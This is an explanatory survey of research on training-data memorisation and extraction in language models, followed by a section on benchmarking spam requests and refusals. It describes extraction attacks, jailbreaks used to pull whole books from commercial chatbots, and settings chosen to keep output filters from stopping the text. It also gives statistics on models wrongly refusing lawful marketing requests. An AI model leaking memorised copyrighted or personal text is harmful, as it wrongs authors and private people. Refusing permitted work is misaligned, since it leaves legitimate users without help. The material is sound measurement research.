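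Another attack assumes an outsider who has a redacted copy of a document and asks the model to fill in only the redacted details. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as prompting with a prefix did. LLaDA filled in 40.5% of email addresses, while a left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% in a greedy prefix test. The left-to-right model again recovered more than LLaDA when the attack also used the text after the gap to choose among candidates.

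Wang and Asokan trained their models five times on the same small collection, so the rates are weak evidence about released models. But the results show that a comparison between two kinds of model can depend on which part of the passage the tester reveals.

### Why a match is not enough

All these methods count matches on training text, but none shows by itself that the model would have failed on similar text outside the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately absurd test: they asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages it had never seen. Someone who tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

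The same mistake is possible with a serious method. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search finds a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of this test on Llama 2 13B. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed, but so did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model's training had ended. The search had put several words of Brunson's remark into the prompt. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this test doesn't show that it did.

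In the first study of extraction from large language models, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that a model also gives high probabilities to number sequences and endlessly repeated phrases. They filtered these out by comparing the model's score with that of a smaller model or a file-compression program. Each filter catches some kinds of predictable text and may miss others.

Cooper and colleagues propose one comparison for all of them. The tester runs the same procedure on training passages and on matched non-training text, which should have the same source, format and length but date from after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have memorised the newer text, so its scores on that text show how well it can do from predictability alone. If a prompt gives away the answer or a passage is trivial to continue, the newer text also scores highly, and training passages need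 a higher score to count as memorised.

### Setting the threshold

A few high scores on newer text don't rule out memorisation, so the tester needs a rule for how high a training passage must score. Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on how scores rank. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a false-positive rate, for example 0.1%, before looking at any scores.
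2. Collect N passages of matched non-training text. In the Wikipedia experiment, N was 5,000.
3. Score each passage by the probability that the model completes its suffix, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the false-positive rate by N + 1 and round down to get K. Here, 0.001 × 5,001 gives K = 5.
5. Take the Kth-highest score as the threshold.
6. Score the training passages in the same way, and count a passage as memorised only if its score is above the threshold. A tie does not count.

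This works because nothing would set one more passage of the newer kind apart from the other 5,000, so its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. It would beat the fifth-highest score only if it ranked in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds however the scores are distributed. The reasoning is similar to that behind exposure, but uses real passages instead of random numbers.

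The number of newer passages limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 passages, the lowest false-positive rate one can guarantee is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of newer passages the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is somewhat too low, although for 95% of sets the true rate at this setting stays below 0.18%.

The guarantee covers one passage at a time. A tester who checks 5,000 passages of unknown origin should expect about five false positives even if the model saw none of them in training, so one flagged passage in a long list is weak evidence. A score below the threshold is not evidence that the model has not memorised the passage, because this prompt may fail to bring it out.

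### Wikipedia passages before and after the cutoff

Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave OLMo 2 32B a 50-token prefix from each passage and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
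| False-positive floor from newer passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Memorisation rate after calibration, at the same rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the floor is 24% of the rate for training passages, so the model could achieve about a quarter of the apparent extraction without memorisation. At 50 tokens, the floor almost disappears. It comes from a single match among the newer passages, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

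The two lower rows reverse the ranking. Ten tokens are so easy to predict that a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, and few training passages reach that. The threshold for a 50-token suffix is below 1 in 100,000, because newer passages almost never reach even that probability. The calibrated rate, which is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate, is more than twice as high for the 50-token suffix. A test with short suffixes therefore detects less memorisation, even though it reports more extraction.

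Some published work relies on very short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model with a detailed summary of a passage from a book, then counts every run of five or more words that the output shares with the book. Cooper and colleagues object that the paper does not compare the results with those for non-training text, and that a summary can supply the characters, events and distinctive phrases that count as matches.

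It is difficult to find newer text that contains no older material. Twelve of the 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages contained some, and ten of these had the highest scores. At the strictest setting, removing the twelve raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%, so leaving older material in the newer set hides memorisation. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the newer passages are harder to predict than the training passages for a reason unrelated to memorisation, the threshold is too low and the test produces more false positives than its stated rate. The calculation cannot detect this, so a reader has to judge whether the two sets are alike.

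Calibration also helps test whether larger models memorise more. Each model gets its own threshold, so a larger model's general skill at prediction no longer counts as memorisation. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, with sampling from the full vocabulary, the calibrated rates were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70% for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. These results support the 2023 finding that larger models memorise more, although the rates for the two larger models are too close to distinguish at the strictest settings.

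### Whole books in Llama 3.1

An author usually wants to know about one book, and an average over thousands of documents is little help with that. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on four whole books. All four were in Books3, a collection Meta had used for training. For comparison, they matched each book with a newer one by the same author that was not in the training data.

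They moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps and computed the probability of the second half of the window (the suffix) given the first. They then removed windows in which the newer book quotes older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", to which Llama assigns high probability. They set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining window in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The share of a book that counts as memorised is the share of its characters covered by at least one suffix above the threshold.

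| Book in the training data | Newer book for comparison | Threshold | Share memorised | Share with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

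The thresholds are very low because the suffix is long. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of 38% per token, and no window of original prose in the new Dan Brown novel had a higher probability. Wikipedia's threshold is much higher, probably because its writing is more formulaic and some older text remains among the newer passages.

These results have no false-positive rate because the thresholds are not based on a random sample. Each threshold is based on the highest score in a single newer book, and a different comparison book could have given a different threshold. However, the last column shows that making the threshold 100,000 times stricter lowers the results by only 3 to 13 percentage points, so the finding that Llama memorised large parts of three books does not depend on the exact threshold.

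Four books are too few to estimate how much of a typical book the model has memorised. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data like the others, but the test found almost no trace of it, so a negative result cannot prove that a developer didn't use a particular book.

Some memorised text can't be extracted in practice. A tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it clears the threshold and a tester can reproduce it within a realistic number of attempts.

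Within 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. Most of the 68.5% is therefore text that the model has encoded but would practically never output through ordinary sampling. Which figure matters more depends on the legal question, since the Munich court looked for a copy inside the model, while the California rulings left open the question of outputting long passages.

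The number of attempts also depends on the method. Beam search recovered 10.4% of the book exactly and 17.1% nearly exactly, with the effort of about 20 samples per passage. However, it returned 800 candidates for each passage, and the researchers used the book to pick the right ones. Taking only the top candidate recovered 6.1% exactly. Every test also started from 50 tokens of the real book, so the figures show what someone who already owns *The Da Vinci Code* can confirm, but not whether a reader without a copy could obtain it from the model.

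### The dispute over what extraction proves

Some researchers doubt that extraction is reliable evidence of memorisation. *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) states the main objection in its title. If a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, a successful completion does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues argue along similar lines in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025).

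Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' examples include lines from the US Constitution, which a model could have learned from any of many slightly different copies. On this view, the completions were memorised and the researchers misclassified them. They add that a result applies only to the procedure and comparison that produced it, so a badly calibrated test can fail without discrediting a well calibrated one.

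Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a text to be in the training data. The critics are right that a model can reproduce text outside its training data if only exact copies count. Many of the counterexamples disappear under the definition used by Cooper and colleagues, which includes near-copies. That definition is better suited to studying what a model has encoded, because changing a comma in a speech does not make it new to the model.

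The first definition still matters to an author who wants to prove that a company copied a particular file. Extraction alone cannot identify the source, because the model might have learned the same words from reviews, quotations or a pirated copy elsewhere. The results on 10-token suffixes also support the critics' narrower warning that a match by itself can mislead.

A cruder objection, that a system which chooses words partly at random will eventually produce any text, does not explain why the most strongly memorised passages are so probable. Drawing 50 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would produce a given passage with a probability of about 10⁻²²⁵. A language model does far better than that on any fluent prose, whether or not it has seen it. Cooper and colleagues therefore point out that the useful comparison is with other fluent prose, and that the most strongly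 memorised passages are many orders of magnitude more probable.

In principle, one could settle the matter for a given passage by training the same model with and without it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) built a test on this idea by training many models on random samples of the data and comparing their scores on the passage. The test suits small models, but hardly anyone could afford to train even a few copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. Hayes and colleagues later applied it to models with up to a billion parameters and, according to Al Sahili and colleagues, found that a passage's vulnerability to the test did not directly track how easily one could extract it.

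Matched text is sometimes unavailable. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to use other detective fiction or English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept these looser comparisons if testers state clearly what newer text they used and how they chose it.

### Reading a developer's memorisation rate

Developers also publish memorisation rates in their model reports, where the greedy prefix-and-suffix test is the standard measure, according to Cooper and colleagues, who cite the 2024 reports on Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5. The Wikipedia results suggest that false positives inflate such a rate very little if the suffixes are 50 tokens long. They also suggest that the rate underestimates what the model has memorised, since greedy decoding gave 0.74% and the calibrated test gave 2.64% on the same passages.

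A low average can also hide heavy memorisation of particular works. A novel is a tiny part of a training set, so a model could have memorised two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* and still show a rate below 1% on a random sample of its training text. A fall in the rate from one model to the next is weak evidence of less memorisation if the developer also changed the sample of passages, the length of the prefix or the tolerance for small edits.

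## Searching chatbots for leaked training text

The tests on OLMo and Llama relied on the probability of every token and a copy of the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chatbot. Someone testing ChatGPT or Gemini usually sees only the replies. If a model would produce a memorised passage once in 3,000 attempts, the tester will almost certainly not see it in ten. The provider may also filter the output, limit the tester's control over how the software picks tokens, or change the model between tests.

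Ahmed and colleagues explain that the prefix-and-suffix test is generally ineffective on chatbots, even when they have memorised the text, because a chatbot given half a paragraph tends to respond to it rather than finish it. A tester therefore needs different prompts to draw out training text, and a way to recognise it in the replies.

### Half a million questions to one chatbot

Perez and colleagues ran the first large automated search of this kind in 2022. They reused the Gopher chatbot's replies to 500,000 machine-written questions and flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, ignoring capitalisation and missing punctuation. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, which had built Gopher, and they could search the training data directly.

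The detector flagged 1,709 replies, or 0.34% of the total. In 821 of them, nearly half, the matching words occurred exactly once in the training data. Some of the copying was harmless or requested. In 106 replies, the model quoted training text because the question asked for a quotation, and in 393 it put the copied words in quotation marks. These two groups may overlap, so at least 1,210 replies copied training text without being asked for a quotation and without using quotation marks.

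These were general conversation starters, such as questions about favourite books, and the language model that wrote them had not been tuned to cause leaks. A search aimed at leaks could well have found a rate higher than 0.34%.

### What a 13-word match proves

A 13-word match could be coincidence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how long chance matches can be by checking news articles newer than the largest public training sets of the time for overlaps with those sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. At the same ratio, 13 words is about 17 tokens, which is within the range of the chance overlaps they found.

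Searching more text also makes coincidental matches more likely. Two unrelated essays will rarely share 13 words in a row, but a reply compared with an entire training set has billions of chances to match. Perez and colleagues did not run their detector on comparable text from outside the training set, such as people's answers to the same questions, so nobody knows how many of the 1,709 matches a writer without access to the training data would also have produced.

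The 821 single-occurrence matches are better evidence, because a stock phrase would normally occur many times, but they can still mislead. In one published example, the chatbot lists its favourite books, and the team traced the list to a user's blog post. The list includes *How to Win Friends and Influence People* by Dale Carnegie, followed by *Walden* by Henry David Thoreau. The first title, its author and the start of the next entry are enough to reach the 13-word minimum for a match. Anyone who likes both books could write them in that order, although the copied stretch may have been longer.

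The single-occurrence matches show that a passage can leak without being repeated in the training data. Perez and colleagues take them to suggest that any training text could leak, which goes further than the evidence.

### Phone numbers and email addresses

The length of a match matters less for personal details, because even a short phone number is sensitive. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number and did the same for email addresses, US social security numbers and home addresses. They used detectors to find text in the right format, then searched the training data for it.

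| Detail requested | Replies containing one | Different ones | Found in the training data | Found there exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| Social security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | Not reported |

Checking only the format would have greatly overstated the leak. About 83% of the phone numbers were not in the training data, so the chatbot had probably made them up. Of the 32 social security numbers that did appear there, 31 looked like dummies such as 123-45-6789, and one may have been real. Only one reply contained a home address, which was apparently invented. The team concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid addresses, although people write addresses in many ways and a fixed pattern may miss some.

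Around 200 of the 479 phone numbers were helplines, such as those for poison control or suicide prevention, which are useful to repeat to somebody who needs them. The chatbot sometimes gave these in the right context, especially numbers that occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. Numbers that occurred fewer than 100 times almost always came up in the wrong context, often as the chatbot's own phone number. A private person's number is likely to be among the rare ones, and a stranger who gets it from a chatbot may call. An invented number can cause the same nuisance if it belongs to someone, but a search for memorised text would miss it.

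### Matching replies against the web

Outside testers can't search a model's training corpus, so early researchers searched Google by hand for suspicious output. They confirmed only about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Nasr and colleagues automated the checking, generating a billion tokens from each of nine open models and matching them by computer. They found between several hundred thousand and several million different memorised passages per model. The earlier count was low in large part because checking by hand had confirmed only a small share of the text that models leaked.

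ChatGPT's training data was secret, so the team merged public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte archive to use as a substitute. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, seemed at first to leak almost nothing. The team then found an unusual kind of prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and output training text about 150 times as often. For about $200, they recovered more than ten thousand training examples. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

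That weakness no longer exists, but the experiment still shows why finding no leaks with ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model won't leak training text. Matching outputs against a web archive also undercounts leaks, because it misses text that was never on the public web or that the archive didn't capture.

Stopping a search too early can make the wrong model look worse. In the tests on open models, the small Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct memorised passages than the larger GPT-Neo 6B. With many more queries, Pythia began to repeat itself, while GPT-Neo kept producing new passages and overtook it.

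### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. Earlier tests had found that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of the thirteen, so they are far from a random sample.

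The team gave the model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If an unbroken stretch of the reply matched at least 60% of a short target passage, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They stopped when the model refused or wrote that the book had ended, when the service returned an error, or when the budget ran out.

The output could be tens of thousands of words long, with small errors and invented passages in between, so neither an exact match nor a simple edit distance would have been much use. The team scored it by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long and almost exact passages:

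1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, and discard any passage shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining passages if no more than ten words separate them, and discard any that are still shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the passages that are left, and divide by the length of the book.

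Two runs can be joined only if the gap between them is about the same length in the book and the output. Suppose a story is 1,000 words long. The model reproduces 70 words, gets one wrong, then reproduces another 50. Much later it reproduces a run of 60. The first two runs join into a passage of 120 matching words, since the wrong word doesn't count. The run of 60 is too far away to join and too short to count alone. Near-verbatim recall is therefore 120/1,000, or 12%, although 18% of the story's words appear in the output.

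The 100-word minimum is more than twice the 38 words that Nasr and colleagues required. It makes chance matches very unlikely, but it misses shorter passages and any that come out in the wrong order.

The team did not need a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Gemini reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at a cost of $2.44, and Grok reproduced 70.3% for $8.16. Both products did have output filters, and the team chose settings that kept these from stopping the text. With a jailbreak, the team recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

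Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The longest near-verbatim passages from Gemini and Grok show how unusual the Harry Potter result was:

| Book | Gemini 2.5 Pro, words | Grok 3, words |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *The Hobbit* | 571 | 1,816 |
| *Frankenstein* | 448 | 275 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 138 | 836 |

Grok's score for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but the book is so long that this amounts to about 3,700 words. In the California case against Meta, neither side's expert got more than 50 words of the authors' books out of a Llama model. The new results don't contradict that evidence, because the books and models differ, but they make it risky to assume that commercial models can only produce snippets.

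For comparison, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training had ended. As expected, none of the models got past the opening stage. This is reassuring, but it is a weaker check than the matched comparisons on open models, because it used only one book and the search ended too early to test whether the scoring method would wrongly count passages from a long output. The length of the extracted passages is better evidence against coincidence, since a model would not produce 9,070 words of Harry Potter by chance.

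Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models. They used different settings for each model, tuned to extract more text, and mostly report the run that recovered the most. For Gemini, the amount recovered varied considerably with settings that control repetition. A fair comparison would need the same effort on every model and many more books.

Near-verbatim recall also excludes copying that is not word for word. When the team asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, the model scored zero, but it wrote a version of the opening scene with the same characters and events. An author might well object to that, and copyright can cover more than exact wording, but the scene isn't evidence of memorised text as these tests measure it.

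### What a refusal says about memorisation

GPT-4.1's 4.0% comes entirely from the book's first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The figure reflects how far the search got and is little guide to how much of the remaining sixteen chapters the model has memorised. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the text from it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that further training made models including GPT-4o reproduce up to 85–90% of some books that were not part of that training, although the count includes matches as short as five words.

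Refusals also depend heavily on the request. *RECAP* (2025), a separate study of copyrighted books, measured how often models declined to continue a given passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2% of these requests and GPT-4.1 refused 2.9%. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini continued the openings of books without objection, while GPT-4.1 refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 96.2% of requests in *RECAP* and all the plain ones in the other study. The different results for Gemini and GPT-4.1 could come from the wording, the passages, or changes that the providers made between the tests. A single refusal rate for "copyrighted text" would be misleading for at least two of these models.

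### HarmBench's test for copyrighted text

Researchers can make results comparable by sending every model the same requests and using the same detector. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *HarmBench*, a public benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 100 of which involve requests for copyrighted text from books or songs.

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count a model as failing a copyright test only if its output contains the actual text. For most of the other behaviours, the model fails if it attempts the task, so malware counts even if it has bugs. That rule would not work for copyright, because if a model asked for a song writes new verses in the same style, it is hard to say whether it tried to recite the original and failed or deliberately avoided copying it.

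They check this with hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number, always the same one for the same text, and nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the text. The benchmark can therefore include fingerprints of song lyrics without distributing the lyrics themselves. An ordinary hash changes completely if one letter changes, so HarmBench uses a technique called MinHash, which also finds near copies. It works roughly as follows:

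1. Cut the original into overlapping chunks, and break each chunk into small pieces, such as short runs of words.
2. Hash every piece in a chunk, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with many different hash functions, so that each chunk ends up with a list of smallest numbers.
4. Treat the model's output in the same way, and compare the lists.

For any one hash function, the chance that two chunks have the same smallest number equals the overlap between them:

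overlap = pieces found in both chunks / pieces found in either chunk

If two chunks have 100 pieces each and share 90, together they have 110 different pieces, so the overlap is 90/110, or 82%. About 82% of the numbers in their lists will agree. Changing a few words lowers this figure a little, while a new song on the same theme would score close to zero.

A strict detector like this cannot distinguish a model that refuses to recite a text from one that is unable to. Koala 7B, a small open model from 2023, produced none of the 100 copyrighted texts when asked directly. Yet it complied with 49.5% of the benchmark's direct requests for ordinary harmful behaviours, so it almost certainly produced no copyrighted texts because it hadn't memorised them. Larger models produced more of the texts. Among three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the share produced on direct request rose from 4% at 7 billion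 parameters to 10% at 14 billion and 26% at 72 billion.

All these models are now old, and with 100 requests per model, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Still, on GPT-4 Turbo the plain request succeeded in 3% of cases and the best search method in 12%, while on Mixtral 8x7B the plain request succeeded in 28% and none of the more elaborate methods did better. More elaborate prompts can get past a refusal, but they can't extract text that the model never memorised.

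### Copying that nobody asked for

All these searches either looked for leaks or asked for a text outright. But people who ask a chatbot for a cover letter or a tutorial expect new writing, and they may publish the result without suspecting that parts of it are copied. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 everyday writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and compared the replies with ten terabytes of web text to measure how often they contained copied text.

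The study's main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of characters in a reply that belong to a run of at least 50 characters found word for word on the web. Across models, the average ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.34% for the Gopher chatbot, which is a share of replies rather than characters. The 50-character minimum is also only eight or nine words, the length of "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

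Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that their matches include both clichés and memorised text. They tried to separate the two by asking the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorisation plays a considerable part. However, more than half of the overlap remained for the later events, whose coverage the models could not have seen.

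People generally copy less than models do. For stories and explanations on the same prompts, the median overlap rate was zero for human writers and as high as 7.5% for some models. Film reviews were an exception, with an average of more than 7% for people. Of 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 122 were copied from older reviews or other websites, and this plagiarism raised the human average.

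About 2.5% of the models' replies contained a copied run of at least 100 characters, but only about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. At that rate, a service that writes a million such replies a day would produce about 100 of the longer copies daily. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest copies contained code, although none of the tasks explicitly asked for it. Factual writing in general produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

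The team also analysed about 73,000 real conversations with older models and found similar rates, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of tasks. Telling the models not to copy existing text lowered the average, from about 16% to 6% for Llama 3.1. Even then, models occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row, so anyone who needs original text still has to check it.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style whose models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, contains a small check for copied text in newer models. The models wrote papers given only the titles and abstracts of published ones, some of which came from a 2019 conference and were therefore probably in the training data. Outside the abstract, the GPT models' papers shared almost no runs of 13 words with the originals. As a baseline for chance, the study also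 compared each generated paper with an unrelated one and found no shared runs of that length.

The Gopher search lacked that baseline, and the result is good news for researchers who draft with these models. But nobody asked the models to recite anything, and most research papers are copied far less widely than Harry Potter, so a model could pass this check and still reproduce most of a famous novel on request.

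## Spam measured by request, refusal and message quality

Testers can check for memorised text by comparing a reply with the original. Spam has no original, so they measure whether the model agrees to write a message, whether the message would work on its readers, whether a mail filter would stop it, and what it costs. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Refusal rates in AIR-Bench

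The simplest test of compliance is to send a model a fixed list of bad requests and count how many it refuses. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built such a list from the 314 narrow risk categories in the AIR 2024 taxonomy. For each category, language models drafted requests and people edited them, usually two or three times, until they had 5 to 10 good ones. GPT-4o then reworded each request twice, once in an unusual dialect and once with an appeal to authority, and people checked the results.

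The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, an average of 18 per category, which is very few for a conclusion about spam alone. If a model refused all 18, the formula for zero failures would still give an upper bound of 15% on its true compliance rate. An average category contains only about six different requests, each in three versions. If the extra versions add no information, the bound rises to 39%.

Each request had to make its bad intent clear to a human reader. This avoids arguments about whether the model should have helped, but it leaves out the harder case of an honest advertisement sent to people who never asked for it.

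GPT-4o scores each reply 0 if it helps with the request, even with a disclaimer, 0.5 if it is evasive or ambiguous, and 1 if it refuses. The refusal rate is the share of replies that score 1, so an evasive reply lowers it as much as a finished spam email does. A model that refuses 9 of 18 requests, evades 6 and writes 3 spam emails has a refusal rate of 50%, although it wrote spam only 17% of the time. Zeng and colleagues overlook this when they describe a model with a refusal rate of 15% as giving potentially harmful help nearly 85% of the time.

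They checked the grader against human labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The AIR-Bench grader's kappa was 0.86, which corresponds to 93% agreement if two graders would agree half the time by chance. Earlier work reached 0.69 with one set of grading instructions for every category, while AIR-Bench has separate instructions for each. The 0.86 covers the whole benchmark, so the grader could be better or worse on spam.

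Among 22 models, average refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Refusal rates also differed greatly between narrow categories. Nearly all the models refused to write hate speech about age, but many wrote it about occupation. Claude's 89% average therefore doesn't show how often it refused to write spam. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how often current models refuse.

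*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises the benchmark for testing models in isolation, one exchange at a time, and for not discussing how its scores translate into risk in deployment. The criticism is especially relevant to spam, because a bulk campaign may consist of many requests that each look like ordinary marketing.

### Requests from researchers

Researchers who needed deceptive emails for their own experiments have also produced some evidence on compliance. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rephrase 200 phishing emails in more professional language. After they discarded refusals and corrupted text, 189 emails remained, so GPT-4o refused at most 11 times. Editing an existing email and writing a new one are different requests, so the refusal rate for one cannot be used as an estimate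 for the other.

In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) asked three newer models to fill in missing links and attachment names in 99 emails, split equally between phishing, spam and legitimate messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually invented plausible ones, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often left placeholders for the links. Toth and colleagues treat the placeholders as mistakes rather than refusals and don't report a refusal rate. Their results still show that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, would do at least part of the work on phishing and spam emails for a research project.

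### When a faulty attempt counts as success

A phishing email with a placeholder instead of a link would not work as it stands, but HarmBench would probably still count it as a successful attack, because outside the copyright tests Mazeika and colleagues require only a clear attempt. Attaching a warning to the email makes no difference. Replies that are very short or vague, or that only discuss the subject, do not count.

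This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness from its ability. If only working output counted, a weak model would look safe, as Koala 7B did on copyrighted text, and would seem to become dangerous when its developer improved it, even if its safeguards stayed the same. Outside the copyright tests, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance to attack within model families, which suggests that the rule works.

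The rule overstates harm if a reader takes the success rate as the share of requests that produce a usable message. If a model attempts 60% of spam requests and 30% of its attempts are usable, HarmBench would report a 60% success rate, but only 18% of requests would produce a usable message.

A usable reply may also add little to what is already available. One member of the team searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. Google was enough for 55% and 50% of the requests from two older sets, but for none from the part of HarmBench that includes specific background information with each request. For spam, the equivalent contrast is between a generic template and an email based on one person's profile. The models of the time complied considerably more often with requests that included background information, where their help was worth more, than with the standard ones.

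Refusal phrases alone are an unreliable sign that a model has refused, because it can begin with an apology and then write the email anyway. Mazeika and colleagues also found that an older detector that mainly searched for such phrases agreed with human labels 70% of the time, compared with 93% for their own trained classifier.

### Refusing lawful marketing

A model can also make the opposite error and refuse to help a business write to its own customers. AIR-Bench would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that people often make for good reasons, because developers are unlikely to block them. That makes sense for a benchmark of clear misuse, but it excludes requests like one for a marketing email.

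To measure wrongful refusals, a tester also needs lawful requests. The tester can pair each spam request with a lawful one that describes the same product and differs only in whether the recipients signed up, then report the model's refusal rate for each type.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many people, because lawful requests are probably far more common than requests for spam. Suppose 20 of 1,000 marketing requests are for spam, and a model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the other 980. It correctly refuses 18 requests and wrongly refuses 49, so nearly three in four of its refusals are wrong. A test that contains only spam requests would not detect these wrongful refusals.

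Paired requests are limited because a spammer can falsely claim that everyone on the list signed up. A model that believes such claims is easy to deceive, but ignoring them means treating honest and dishonest senders alike. Better refusal training cannot fully solve this because the model has no way to check the mailing list.

### Whether the message would work

The most direct test of a message is to send it to people and count how many respond. An easier test is to have researchers read it and judge whether it is realistic. Most of this work concerns phishing, and the results may not apply to bulk advertising that doesn't rely on deception.

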